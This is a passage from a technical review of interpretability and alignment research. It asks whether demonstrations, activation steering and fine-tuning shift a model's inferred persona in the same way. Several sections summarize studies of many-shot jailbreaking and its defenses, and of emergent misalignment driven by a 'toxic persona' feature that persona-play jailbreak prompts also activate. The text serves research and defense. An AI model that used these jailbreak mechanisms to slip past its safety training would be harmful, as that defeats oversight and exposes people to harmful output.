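A better Bayesian explanation of the warning's effect is that harmful answers written by someone else to manipulate the model are not evidence about how the Assistant behaves. The warning therefore moves the likelihood ratio of every demonstration toward 1, so a single sentence can cancel all 205 of them. This explanation predicts that further demonstrations would hardly matter once the warning is there. Anil and colleagues saw a similar pattern with shorter prompts, which fits, but they did not report how the curve's exponent changed.

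A simpler explanation is where the text was placed in the prompt. The refusals came at the start, while the warning came at both the start and the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of position directly in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) by adding one fixed example of a refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Position of the refusal | Success rate of harmful prompts |
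|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Start | 58.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% |
| End, after the final question | 4.2% |

The order of independent evidence should not change its total weight, so to explain the effect of position, a Bayesian account needs at least a rule that gives recent evidence more weight. The figure for the end position exaggerates the problem, because a refusal placed there also separates the harmful question from the model's reply. The gap between the start and middle positions does not have this flaw and is still 15.5 percentage points.

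The success rate also stayed at or below 4.2% with the refusal at the end as the number of harmful demonstrations grew from 32 to 256. If the refusal only subtracted a fixed amount from the log-odds, more demonstrations should eventually have outweighed it. Chen and colleagues instead explain their defense with the gradient account, in which harmful demonstrations act like small steps of fine-tuning and the refusal acts like one large step back. But their approximate formula adds the two shifts, so it doesn't predict an effect of position either.

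Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that demonstrations of safe behavior can make a model's responses less safe. The demonstrations raised the rate of safe responses by 2.0% on average when the developer's instructions described the model as a safe assistant, but lowered it by 6.6% when the instructions set safe responses as a task. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to Bayesian inference about the assistant's role, and the loss to the demonstrations drawing attention away from the instructions. An account that needs a different mechanism for each result is hard to refute, but the loss is a problem for pure Bayesian updating, because safe examples should not favor an unsafe persona.

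Context length alone may also matter. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that safety instructions worked less well as the context grew, until a model with them did worse than one without. Defenses that changed the model's activations at every token remained effective. The paper also cites earlier findings that a long harmless context can weaken safety behavior by itself. Harmless text gives little reason to infer a harmful persona, so part of the rise in a many-shot curve may be due to length rather than evidence. Harmless prompts of the same length would be a useful control.

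### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) provide the strongest evidence that training can change more than the prior, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences for the model to continue. They then measured the slope of the NLL curve on a logarithmic scale, where a slope of zero means that demonstrations have no effect.

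For insults, training changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001. On three sets of harmful requests, the slopes after training were −0.011, 0.010 and 0.002, all significantly flatter than before. After seeing 48 demonstrations of insults, the original model gave responses that two other language models rated as appropriate only 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the trained model. The trained model did as well as the original on a harmless task that it could learn only from demonstrations, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

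Ackerman and Panickssery succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not, which they attribute to an additional defense called input sanitization. The model's host strips out the special markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, and their training set included prompts treated this way. The number of demonstrations may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so their defense did not have to work on prompts longer than those in training.

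A flat curve could still come from a very low prior, as at the start of the worked example with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. The prompts in this experiment were at most 8,192 tokens long, which may have been too short to show a later climb. For the set of harmful requests with a slope of −0.011, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would start giving harmful answers at about 256 demonstrations.

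The slope of 0.010 is harder to explain this way. It means that harmful answers to requests not used in training became less likely as harmful demonstrations accumulated. If each persona's predictions stay fixed, demonstrations that favor the compliant persona can only make its answers more likely. Training seems to have changed what the model infers from the demonstrations. In the training examples, a long run of harmful answers always came before a refusal or a polite answer, so the model may have learned that such a run predicts a refusal. Shifts in wording could also contribute, because the NLL is averaged over the tokens of long answers.

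A defender of reweighting could say that the model already had a concept of an assistant that recognizes planted dialogue, and that training only raised the prior on that concept. That claim would differ from the one about suppressed behavior, since the many-shot curve could then stay flat at any length. Other training-based defenses look more like a general shift toward refusing. Chen and colleagues tested one called MUSE, which cut the success rate of many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.5% to 25.0%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on one test from 9% to 28%.

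Repeating Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment with much longer prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If training only made the compliant persona rarer, the curve should eventually fall as steeply as before training. If training changed the evidence each demonstration provides, the curve should stay flat well beyond the lengths used in training.

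## Whether demonstrations and activation steering add up

Safety training changes many things in a model at once, so it is hard to tell whether it lowers the prior or weakens the evidence. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, leaves the weights and prompt unchanged, and researchers can set its strength exactly. If demonstrations supply evidence and steering shifts the prior, their effects should add on the log-odds scale. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on persona questionnaires like those used in earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking.

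### Why steering might act like a prior

To make a steering vector, the researchers took questions with answers that match a persona and questions with answers that don't. They recorded the activations in one layer at the last token, averaged them within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \text{mean activation}(\text{matching}) - \text{mean activation}(\text{not matching}).$$

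Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single question. While the model runs, the researchers add $m \cdot d$ to the activations in that layer. The number $m$ is the steering size, and a negative $m$ pushes the model away from the persona.

The link to the prior depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation vector $v$ is a sum of concept directions, nearly at right angles to each other, with weights that measure how strongly each concept is present. A simple linear formula can then read off the log-odds of a concept. If its direction is $d$, and $k$ is a constant,

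$$\text{log-odds}(v) = d \cdot v + k, \qquad \text{log-odds}(v + m d) = d \cdot v + k + m \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

Steering therefore adds $a \cdot m$, where $a = \lVert d \rVert^2$, regardless of how the prompt has changed $v$. In Bayes' rule, the prior log-odds are the term that does not depend on the prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues treat the shift as a change in the prior. They estimate $a$ from behavior because a vector made from averages only approximates the model's own direction.

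Calling the shift from steering a change in the prior is partly a convention, since a fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant. The testable claim is that the shift does not depend on the number of demonstrations in the prompt. If steering instead changed how much evidence each demonstration provides, its effect would grow as demonstrations were added.

### The formula and an example

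Adding the discounted evidence from demonstrations gives the full model for $N$ demonstrations:

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering. Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of a persona-matching answer as equal to the posterior of the persona. With steering, the crossover point, where the odds are even, becomes

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

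Take $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which are made-up values.

| Steering size $m$ | Log-odds with no demonstrations | Crossover point $N^*$ | Probability after 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | 64 | 0.02 |
| 0 | −6 | 36 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −4 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.88 |

With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, raising $m$ from 0 to 2 turns a rare behavior into the usual one, although its log-odds rise by only 4. Successive equal steps in $m$ reduce the number of demonstrations needed by 28, 20 and 12. Without the discount on later evidence, each step would reduce it by the same amount.

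### The test

The five questionnaires covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. "Yes" matched the persona on half of them, so a bias toward "yes" would not look like a change of persona.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each questionnaire, Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 29 steering sizes, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random prompts per combination. They fitted the four parameters $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the resulting 725 averages. They then repeatedly left out two or three neighboring steering sizes and predicted their results from the rest.

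This test produced the correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities. The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Steering toward a persona shifted the whole learning curve toward fewer demonstrations, and steering away from it shifted the curve toward more, as the formula predicts.

The formula also worked, less precisely, for traits the model already favors, such as an interest in science (correlation of 0.87). In another task, the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and the correlation was 0.96.

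### How strong the evidence is

These are good predictions for four parameters, but the test is easier than the correlations suggest. Most of the steering sizes were only 0.1 apart, so when one was left out of the fit, the fit usually still included sizes close to it. Many of the averages were also near 1, where very different log-odds give almost the same probability. A formula in which steering and demonstrations interact could therefore fit nearly as well, and Bigelow and colleagues do not report testing one.

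Averaging over prompts is another problem, because effects that add in log-odds on every prompt need not add in the log-odds of the average probability. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −4 and half have +4, so the average probability is 0.5. Steering that adds 2 to every prompt's log-odds raises the average probability only to 0.56, which looks like a shift of 0.23 in log-odds. As with the learning curves, a stricter test would need the results for each prompt.

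Even exact addition would not show that the model infers a persona. The formula is an ordinary logistic regression on steering size and discounted prompt length. If a copying mechanism raised the matching answer's score with each demonstration, and steering directly raised the same score, the two effects would add in this way without any prior. The Bayesian account still deserves credit for predicting the pattern.

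Steering also behaves like a prior only over a limited range. The expected S-shaped response held for $m$ between −3 and 3 on the three questionnaires about harmful traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. At larger sizes, the probability drifted toward chance, 0.5, even after many demonstrations, whereas an ever higher prior should have taken it to 1. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that large steering pushes the activations outside the region where they represent beliefs.

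Within that range, steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. It had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model. That model might represent the persona nonlinearly or not represent it distinctly, or the averaging method might have missed the right direction. The additive formula can't distinguish between these explanations, and this single failure isn't enough to refute it.

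When Bigelow and colleagues put demonstrations before the questions used to compute a vector, the vector's direction changed sharply with the first demonstration. The new vectors also had weaker effects than the original when all were scaled to the same length. If a persona had one fixed direction, the difference between matching and non-matching answers should point the same way whatever came before them. Bigelow and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

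*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such changes. Lampinen and colleagues found directions in Gemma 3 27B that separate true answers from false ones. During role-play conversations, for example about whether an AI is conscious, true and false answers to questions on the topic swapped places along that direction, while answers to unrelated science questions stayed roughly where they were. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. So $a$ may be constant for a list of similar demonstrations but not for ordinary dialogue. A Bayesian could explain this as the conversation changing the character the model was simulating, but the formula would then need a term for the interaction between context and steering.

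### From two personas to a space of concepts

The formula allows only two possibilities, the target persona and everything else. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a "conceptual belief space", in which related concepts lie close together and a text moves the model's beliefs along a path.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read short stories and rated, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating falls when a boy drops into a hole, sadness rises when he finds trapped creatures, and both reverse when he frees them. Linear probes predicted the emotion ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

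The researchers also reduced the ratings and the activations to low-dimensional maps and compared the distances between emotions on each, which had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was still 0.71 for a deliberately arbitrary set of concepts, so much of the agreement may arise because some concepts tend to occur in the same stories.

Steering toward one emotion changed the others too. Pushing toward sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distances on the map partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. This conflicts with the two-persona formula's simplifying assumption that different concepts lie nearly at right angles, so that steering one doesn't change the others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) concludes more generally that good steering requires the right geometry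 as well as the right direction.

The richer account predicts less, however. The researchers do not try to fit a prior and a rate of evidence, because sentences in a story vary so much in what they reveal. The ratings are also an uncertain measure of the model's beliefs, since a sadness rating of 7 out of 10 might mean that the story is fairly sad rather than that the model thinks there is a 70% chance it is sad.

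### Fine-tuning in the place of steering

The formula from Bigelow and colleagues implies a test for fine-tuning, though they did not fine-tune any models. If fine-tuning only reweights personas, it should change only $b$, and steering could cancel that change. Fine-tuning would lower $\gamma$ if it weakened the evidence from each demonstration.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Why Steering Works*, but they did not vary the number of demonstrations. They trained a change $\Delta W$ to the weights in one layer and multiplied it by $m$, so that $m = 0$ is the original model and $m = 1$ is the fine-tuned one. They used the same psychopathy questionnaire as Bigelow and colleagues, and the same layers of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For both weight changes and steering vectors, the log-odds of the target answer rose roughly linearly for small $m$, then curved and leveled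 off.

The similar curves make it plausible that fine-tuning can supply the $a \cdot m$ term, but they are weak evidence because almost any smooth effect looks like a straight line if the change is small enough. Vectors made by subtracting averages also had much weaker effects than training. They raised accuracy on the questionnaire from 50% to only 53% and 55% in the two models, while trained weight changes reached 96% to 100%. Experiments with these vectors may therefore provide little evidence about changes as large as those from training.

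*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that small changes to weights and to activations have closely related effects. The paper's trained form of steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average. But its adjustments can depend on the current activations, and so on the prompt, whereas a shift of the prior must be the same for every prompt.

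Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested how much of fine-tuning's effect is a constant shift in activations. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix, and split its effect on the activations into a part shared by all inputs and a part that varies between them. Across 18 models, the shared part alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks. It kept 88% on four traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate. They then trained only one constant vector per layer, and average accuracy on the tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA.

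That is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning resembles steering, and it is surprisingly strong. It does not show that fine-tuning only changes a prior, because the models could also use constant vectors to learn an arbitrary lookup table that pretraining could not have supplied. Later layers combine the constant vector with the other activations, so the same vector can have different effects on different inputs.

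Demonstrations relied less on a constant shift than LoRA did. When Gröger and colleagues put four demonstrations in the prompt, the part of their effect shared by all questions kept 64% of the improvement on the traits, compared with 87% for LoRA in the same runs. The shared shift from demonstrations was also nearly perpendicular to the one from training, although their effects on the activations partly aligned in later layers. The two effects could still add up, because shifts in different directions can raise the same log-odds. But the results rule out the simplest account, in which a prompt and a weight update move the model along a single line.

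## Whether prompts and training move the same internal directions

If the reweighting view is right, a network might have a single internal variable for the current task or persona. Demonstrations would set it for one prompt, fine-tuning would change its default value, and later layers would use the value regardless of its source. The nearly perpendicular activation shifts that Gröger and colleagues measured are evidence against this, but much of each shift may be unrelated to the task. Other researchers have looked for the task variable itself.

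### Extracting a task from demonstrations

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched the outputs of attention heads. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they ran a model on many prompts that demonstrate the task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, which hides the rule, and ran the model again. During this second run they replaced one head's output $a$ with its earlier average $\bar a$ and measured

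$$\text{effect} = p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, a := \bar a) - p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

An attention head that carries information about the task makes the right answer more likely even when the prompt no longer shows the rule. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

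To test the vector, they gave the model a question without demonstrations and added the vector to the hidden state (the activations that each layer reads and updates) about a third of the way through the network. They did the same with shuffled prompts. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
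| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test used only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper demonstrations, so the figures show how much of the in-context ability the vector carries. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about a word's meaning, adding the vector for opposites raised the share of completions containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers later computation rather than directly promoting particular answers.

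Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether demonstrations affect the answer only through such a vector. Their prompts ended with a query word and an arrow, after which the model had to answer. They ran the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query and copied the hidden state at the arrow in a middle layer. They then pasted this state into a run with the real query and no demonstrations. Across 18 tasks and seven models, these runs kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the models reached only 10% to 20% with neither demonstrations nor the vector.

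In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and pasted in the vector for a different task. The output mostly matched the vector's task. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

These results are good, but they come from easy tasks with one-token answers, and they don't show how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt. If so, it summarizes the demonstrations and need not encode an inference about which stored task produced them.

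### Which heads carry the task

If function vectors account for most of what models learn from demonstrations in a prompt, copying by induction heads should matter less than it first seemed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others.

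However, heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

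Olsson and colleagues' measure is the drop in loss over the course of a text. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though their lead shrank as models grew. The two findings are compatible because copying by induction heads helps a model predict long stretches of ordinary text, while function-vector heads help it follow demonstrations.

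Part of the result follows from the definitions. Function-vector heads are identified by how much they raise the probability of right answers after demonstrations, while induction heads are identified by where they attend in repeated random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by testing accuracy on tasks they had not used to select the heads. They also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but the reverse never happened. They suggest that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

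### Hidden states as mixtures of tasks

A function vector shows that a model can represent one task. The Bayesian account needs more, because with few demonstrations the model should hold several tasks at once, weighted by their posterior. Yan and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on sequences from three known tasks, where they could compute the exact posterior. They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state late in sequences from task $k$, minus the average over all tasks. Their proposed formula for the hidden state after $t$ tokens is

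$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and the coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive and add up to one. The Bayesian prediction is that $\beta_{t,k}$ equals the posterior of task $k$.

The formula accounted for nearly all the variation in hidden states in most layers, though it fitted less well early in a sequence and in the last layers. The coefficients also closely followed the exact posterior, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in a network trained on three Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before). Random vectors of the same length did not track the posterior.

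Yan and colleagues then overwrote the coefficients in this network with random mixtures. For each mixture, they measured the KL divergence between the network's forecast and the one Bayes' rule gives.

| Change to the hidden state | Gap from the Bayesian forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Chosen mixture | 0.062 |
| Only the likeliest task in the mixture | 0.092 |
| Chosen mixture, two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
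| Chosen mixture, all three vectors assigned to the wrong tasks | 0.198 |

Pushing the network entirely toward the most likely task worked less well than pushing it toward each task in the right proportion. The difference is modest, but one would expect it if later layers use the coefficients as probabilities and not just to identify the most likely task.

Yan and colleagues also tested the separate directions that such networks use for new tasks. They trained networks on three common tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones. In networks trained on many rare tasks, removing the directions of the common tasks' vectors eliminated most or all of the benefit of context on the common tasks, but at most 13% of it on new tasks. Removing a small set of nearly perpendicular directions eliminated 85% to 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on the common ones.

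In the Markov-chain network, the switch to this second method depended on how much training data each rare task had. When Yan and colleagues held that amount fixed, the network kept retrieving stored tasks with up to 256 rare tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' earlier regression experiments, however, extra training per task did not undo the switch, so the cause may differ between settings.

Some hidden variables have no task vector. In one experiment, the variable was a string of matching brackets scattered through random tokens. The network learned to predict the brackets almost as well as possible, but its hidden states did not settle into a fixed pattern for each string, because it had to track which brackets were still open. A latent concept that unfolds over time, such as the plot of a story, might also lack a task vector.

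Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest coefficient matched the correct task, out of five word tasks, no more often than chance after one demonstration, but at least 97% of the time after four. For unnatural variants, such as answers spelled in reverse, the hidden state never came close to any task vector. One model, Gemma-3-4B, did not separate the familiar tasks from the unnatural ones.

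### The persona test

The same method can be applied to personas. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lists of up to 128 first-person statements typical of psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness, followed by a cue for another statement. They built a vector for each persona from separate lists of 128 statements and fitted the hidden state at the cue as a mixture of the three. These are the results for lists of psychopathy statements:

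| Statements | Psychopathy coefficient | Interest in science | Agreeableness | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The matching coefficient ended at an average of 0.96 across the three personas. Yan and colleagues describe this as qualitative evidence, since nobody knows the model's true posterior over personas.

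The final value is less informative than it looks because the persona vectors came from lists of the same length, so a full list should land near its own vector whatever the vector encodes. The path toward that value is more informative, and it doesn't look much like a posterior. The first statement raises the odds of psychopathy over interest in science from 1 to about 1.5, but the next 15 together raise them only to 2.9. After sixteen statements, a posterior should strongly favor one of two such different personas. A discount on later evidence, like the one in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, could slow the rise, but it would have to be severe.

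Mixed lists raise a further problem. Yan and colleagues combined psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32, and the psychopathy coefficient rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). If a single persona wrote the whole list, the posterior probability of the psychopathy persona should instead jump near an even split. For example, if each statement multiplies the odds by 3 in favor of its own persona, a list with 24 psychopathy and 8 science statements favors psychopathy by $3^{16}$, or about 43 million to 1, so the posterior should be almost exactly 1.

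Plain averaging of the statements would produce a straight line, which fits the conjecture that task vectors are linear combinations of demonstrations. A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the latent concept is a person with a mixture of traits, and that the model correctly estimates the mixture. But the coefficient would then measure how much of a trait the person has rather than how probable a persona is.

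The coefficient does correlate with behavior. In a yes-or-no version with five personas, its correlation with the log-odds of the matching answer was 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. But the coefficient and the log-odds both rise as the prompt gets longer, so a high correlation was likely anyway.

### What fine-tuning does to function vectors

If fine-tuning only reweights tasks, it should change which function vector a prompt brings out, but not what the model does once that vector is in place. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used this distinction to study why models lose abilities. They trained four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a sequence of new tasks and tracked performance on four general tests, including commonsense questions and object counting.

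Scores on a test tended to fall when the test's function vector moved away from the original and to recover when it moved back. Jiang and colleagues then added the original model's function vector to the fine-tuned models, which raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, by 7.3 points on average in one set of runs. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised another HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them, which agrees with Kotha and colleagues' account of forgetting as a mistaken guess about the task.

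The second intervention is better evidence than the first. Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors also help models that have lost no abilities, so a gain from adding one doesn't prove that fine-tuning had suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues also tested the added vector at five layers and reported the best result, which makes a positive finding more likely.

Jiang and colleagues' scores are hard to explain by reweighting alone. Before Llama 2 7B learned a series of classification tasks, five demonstrations raised its average on the general tests from 42.2 to 46.6. After training, they lowered it from 37.7 to 27.0. If training had only lowered the prior of the old tasks, demonstrations should have made up some of the drop. Jiang and colleagues explain that training distorted the mapping from prompts to function vectors. But under Bayes' rule, the prior and each task's predictions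 determine that mapping, so it can't become distorted on its own while the predictions stay fixed.

They also trained models with two added penalties. The first penalized changes to the outputs of the function-vector heads, and the second penalized differences between the new model's answers and those of the old model with its function vector added. For the same model and tasks, this brought the average score with demonstrations back to within about a point of its original level. So the heads likely matter for forgetting, although the second penalty would probably have helped by itself.

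Other comparisons suggest that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a model's hidden states in different ways even when they improve accuracy by similar amounts. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They clustered the hidden states at the last token and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

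With five demonstrations, the score in the early layers of Llama 3 8B reached 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without demonstrations. Fine-tuning produced no such clusters and mainly affected later layers, where hidden states grouped more clearly by the letter of the answer. But the demonstrations were on the same subject as the question, so some of the early clustering may simply reflect the subject of the surrounding text.

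*IA2* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning improves when it also trains a model to match the activations that demonstrations produce. This would be surprising if ordinary fine-tuning already produced those activations. The result is consistent with the idea that prompting and fine-tuning can use the same internal states but usually don't.

### Persona vectors and the toxic persona

The evidence for a shared variable is stronger for character traits. Researchers find persona vectors, the directions that track traits, by the same subtraction of averages that Bigelow and colleagues used for steering. Lambert explains that they can start from just a written description of the trait. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested the single refusal). In that study,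 training data, system prompts and demonstrations of a trait could all move the model along the same vector. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that shifts during training amount to conditioning.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* examines one such shift in GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. This second network breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions and steered the model with each. Ten had an especially strong effect on misbehavior.

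The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which in web text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Prompts that ask the model to play a persona to get around its safety training also activate the feature. So in this case a prompt and a weight update act on the same direction, which existed before fine-tuning.

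The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model showed no misbehavior on the test questions. Misbehavior appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code. A variable that tracked log-odds would act like this, because raising a persona's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a large shift in log-odds but would be hard to notice in the answers. However, any internal quantity that has to pass a threshold before behavior changes would show the same pattern.

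Fine-tuning did more than strengthen this one feature. The toxic persona feature led to illegal recommendations but not to factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did produce. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in four open-weight models, where fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering previously well-behaved models with individual features caused misbehavior in up to 62% of their answers. The web documents that best matched the features were often about villains and domination.

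The method is biased toward finding that fine-tuning reuses old features. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text learns to describe activations in terms of what that text contains, so it could easily miss a feature that fine-tuning created. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry, that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones and so get more attention.

### The Assistant axis

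The Assistant is the persona that developers most want to control, and it too seems to come partly from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions. They then averaged each model's activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the roles differ.

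In all three models, the first of these directions ran from fantastical characters to professional roles like "reviewer" and "consultant". The default Assistant was near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to describe themselves as someone else. Qwen's responses, for example, included an invented birthplace and years of work experience.

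Adding the axis to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B made them complete openings like "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. This is good evidence that post-training built on an existing direction rather than creating a new one, because the base models had not been trained to play the Assistant.

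The position on the axis seems to reflect the role that the current message calls for more than evidence accumulated over the conversation. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the content of the latest user message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous response ($R^2$ of 0.10). If the position were a running total of evidence, each message should predict the change, and the position should depend on the whole conversation. Lu and colleagues note that user messages themselves depend on the earlier conversation, so the test does not completely separate the two explanations.

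### When a direction holds a probability

Prompts and training could share a direction just because it is a bottleneck on the way to the output. If both make a model sarcastic, any activation pattern needed to write sarcasm will be active in both cases. Function vectors work in early and middle layers and lose their effect later, so they are not bottlenecks at the very end of the network. But a persona vector could still encode a manner of speaking that both prompts and training use, without representing any belief about who is speaking.

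A direction can control a model's answers without encoding its posterior over hidden tasks. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to a speaker who answers "yes" half the time. Another assigns probability 0.5 to a speaker who always says "yes" and 0.5 to one who never does. Both predict "yes" with probability 0.5, and steering could raise that probability in either model. After a single "yes", the first model should still predict 0.5, while the second should predict another "yes" with probability 1. Before that answer, a direction that encodes the posterior must therefore differ between the two models, while one that encodes only the tendency to say "yes" would be the same.

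Researchers could test this by setting the internal variable to a posterior of 0.42 in the earlier worked example with two candidate tasks. The model should then give the next answer a probability of 0.55. One further demonstration should raise that probability to 0.71, because it triples the odds of the target task. A direction that merely promotes the answer could also produce 0.55, but it would reach 0.71 only by chance. Yan and colleagues carried out the first half of this test in small networks, and they list causal tests with persona vectors in pretrained models as future work.

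To extend the test to fine-tuning, researchers could fine-tune a model until the variable reads 0.42 without any demonstrations, then use demonstrations to bring the original model to the same reading. If both methods set the same posterior, the two models should give the same answers to new questions about the task and respond the same way to the next demonstration. If the readings matched but the responses differed, prompts and training would be moving the same internal direction without setting the same posterior.

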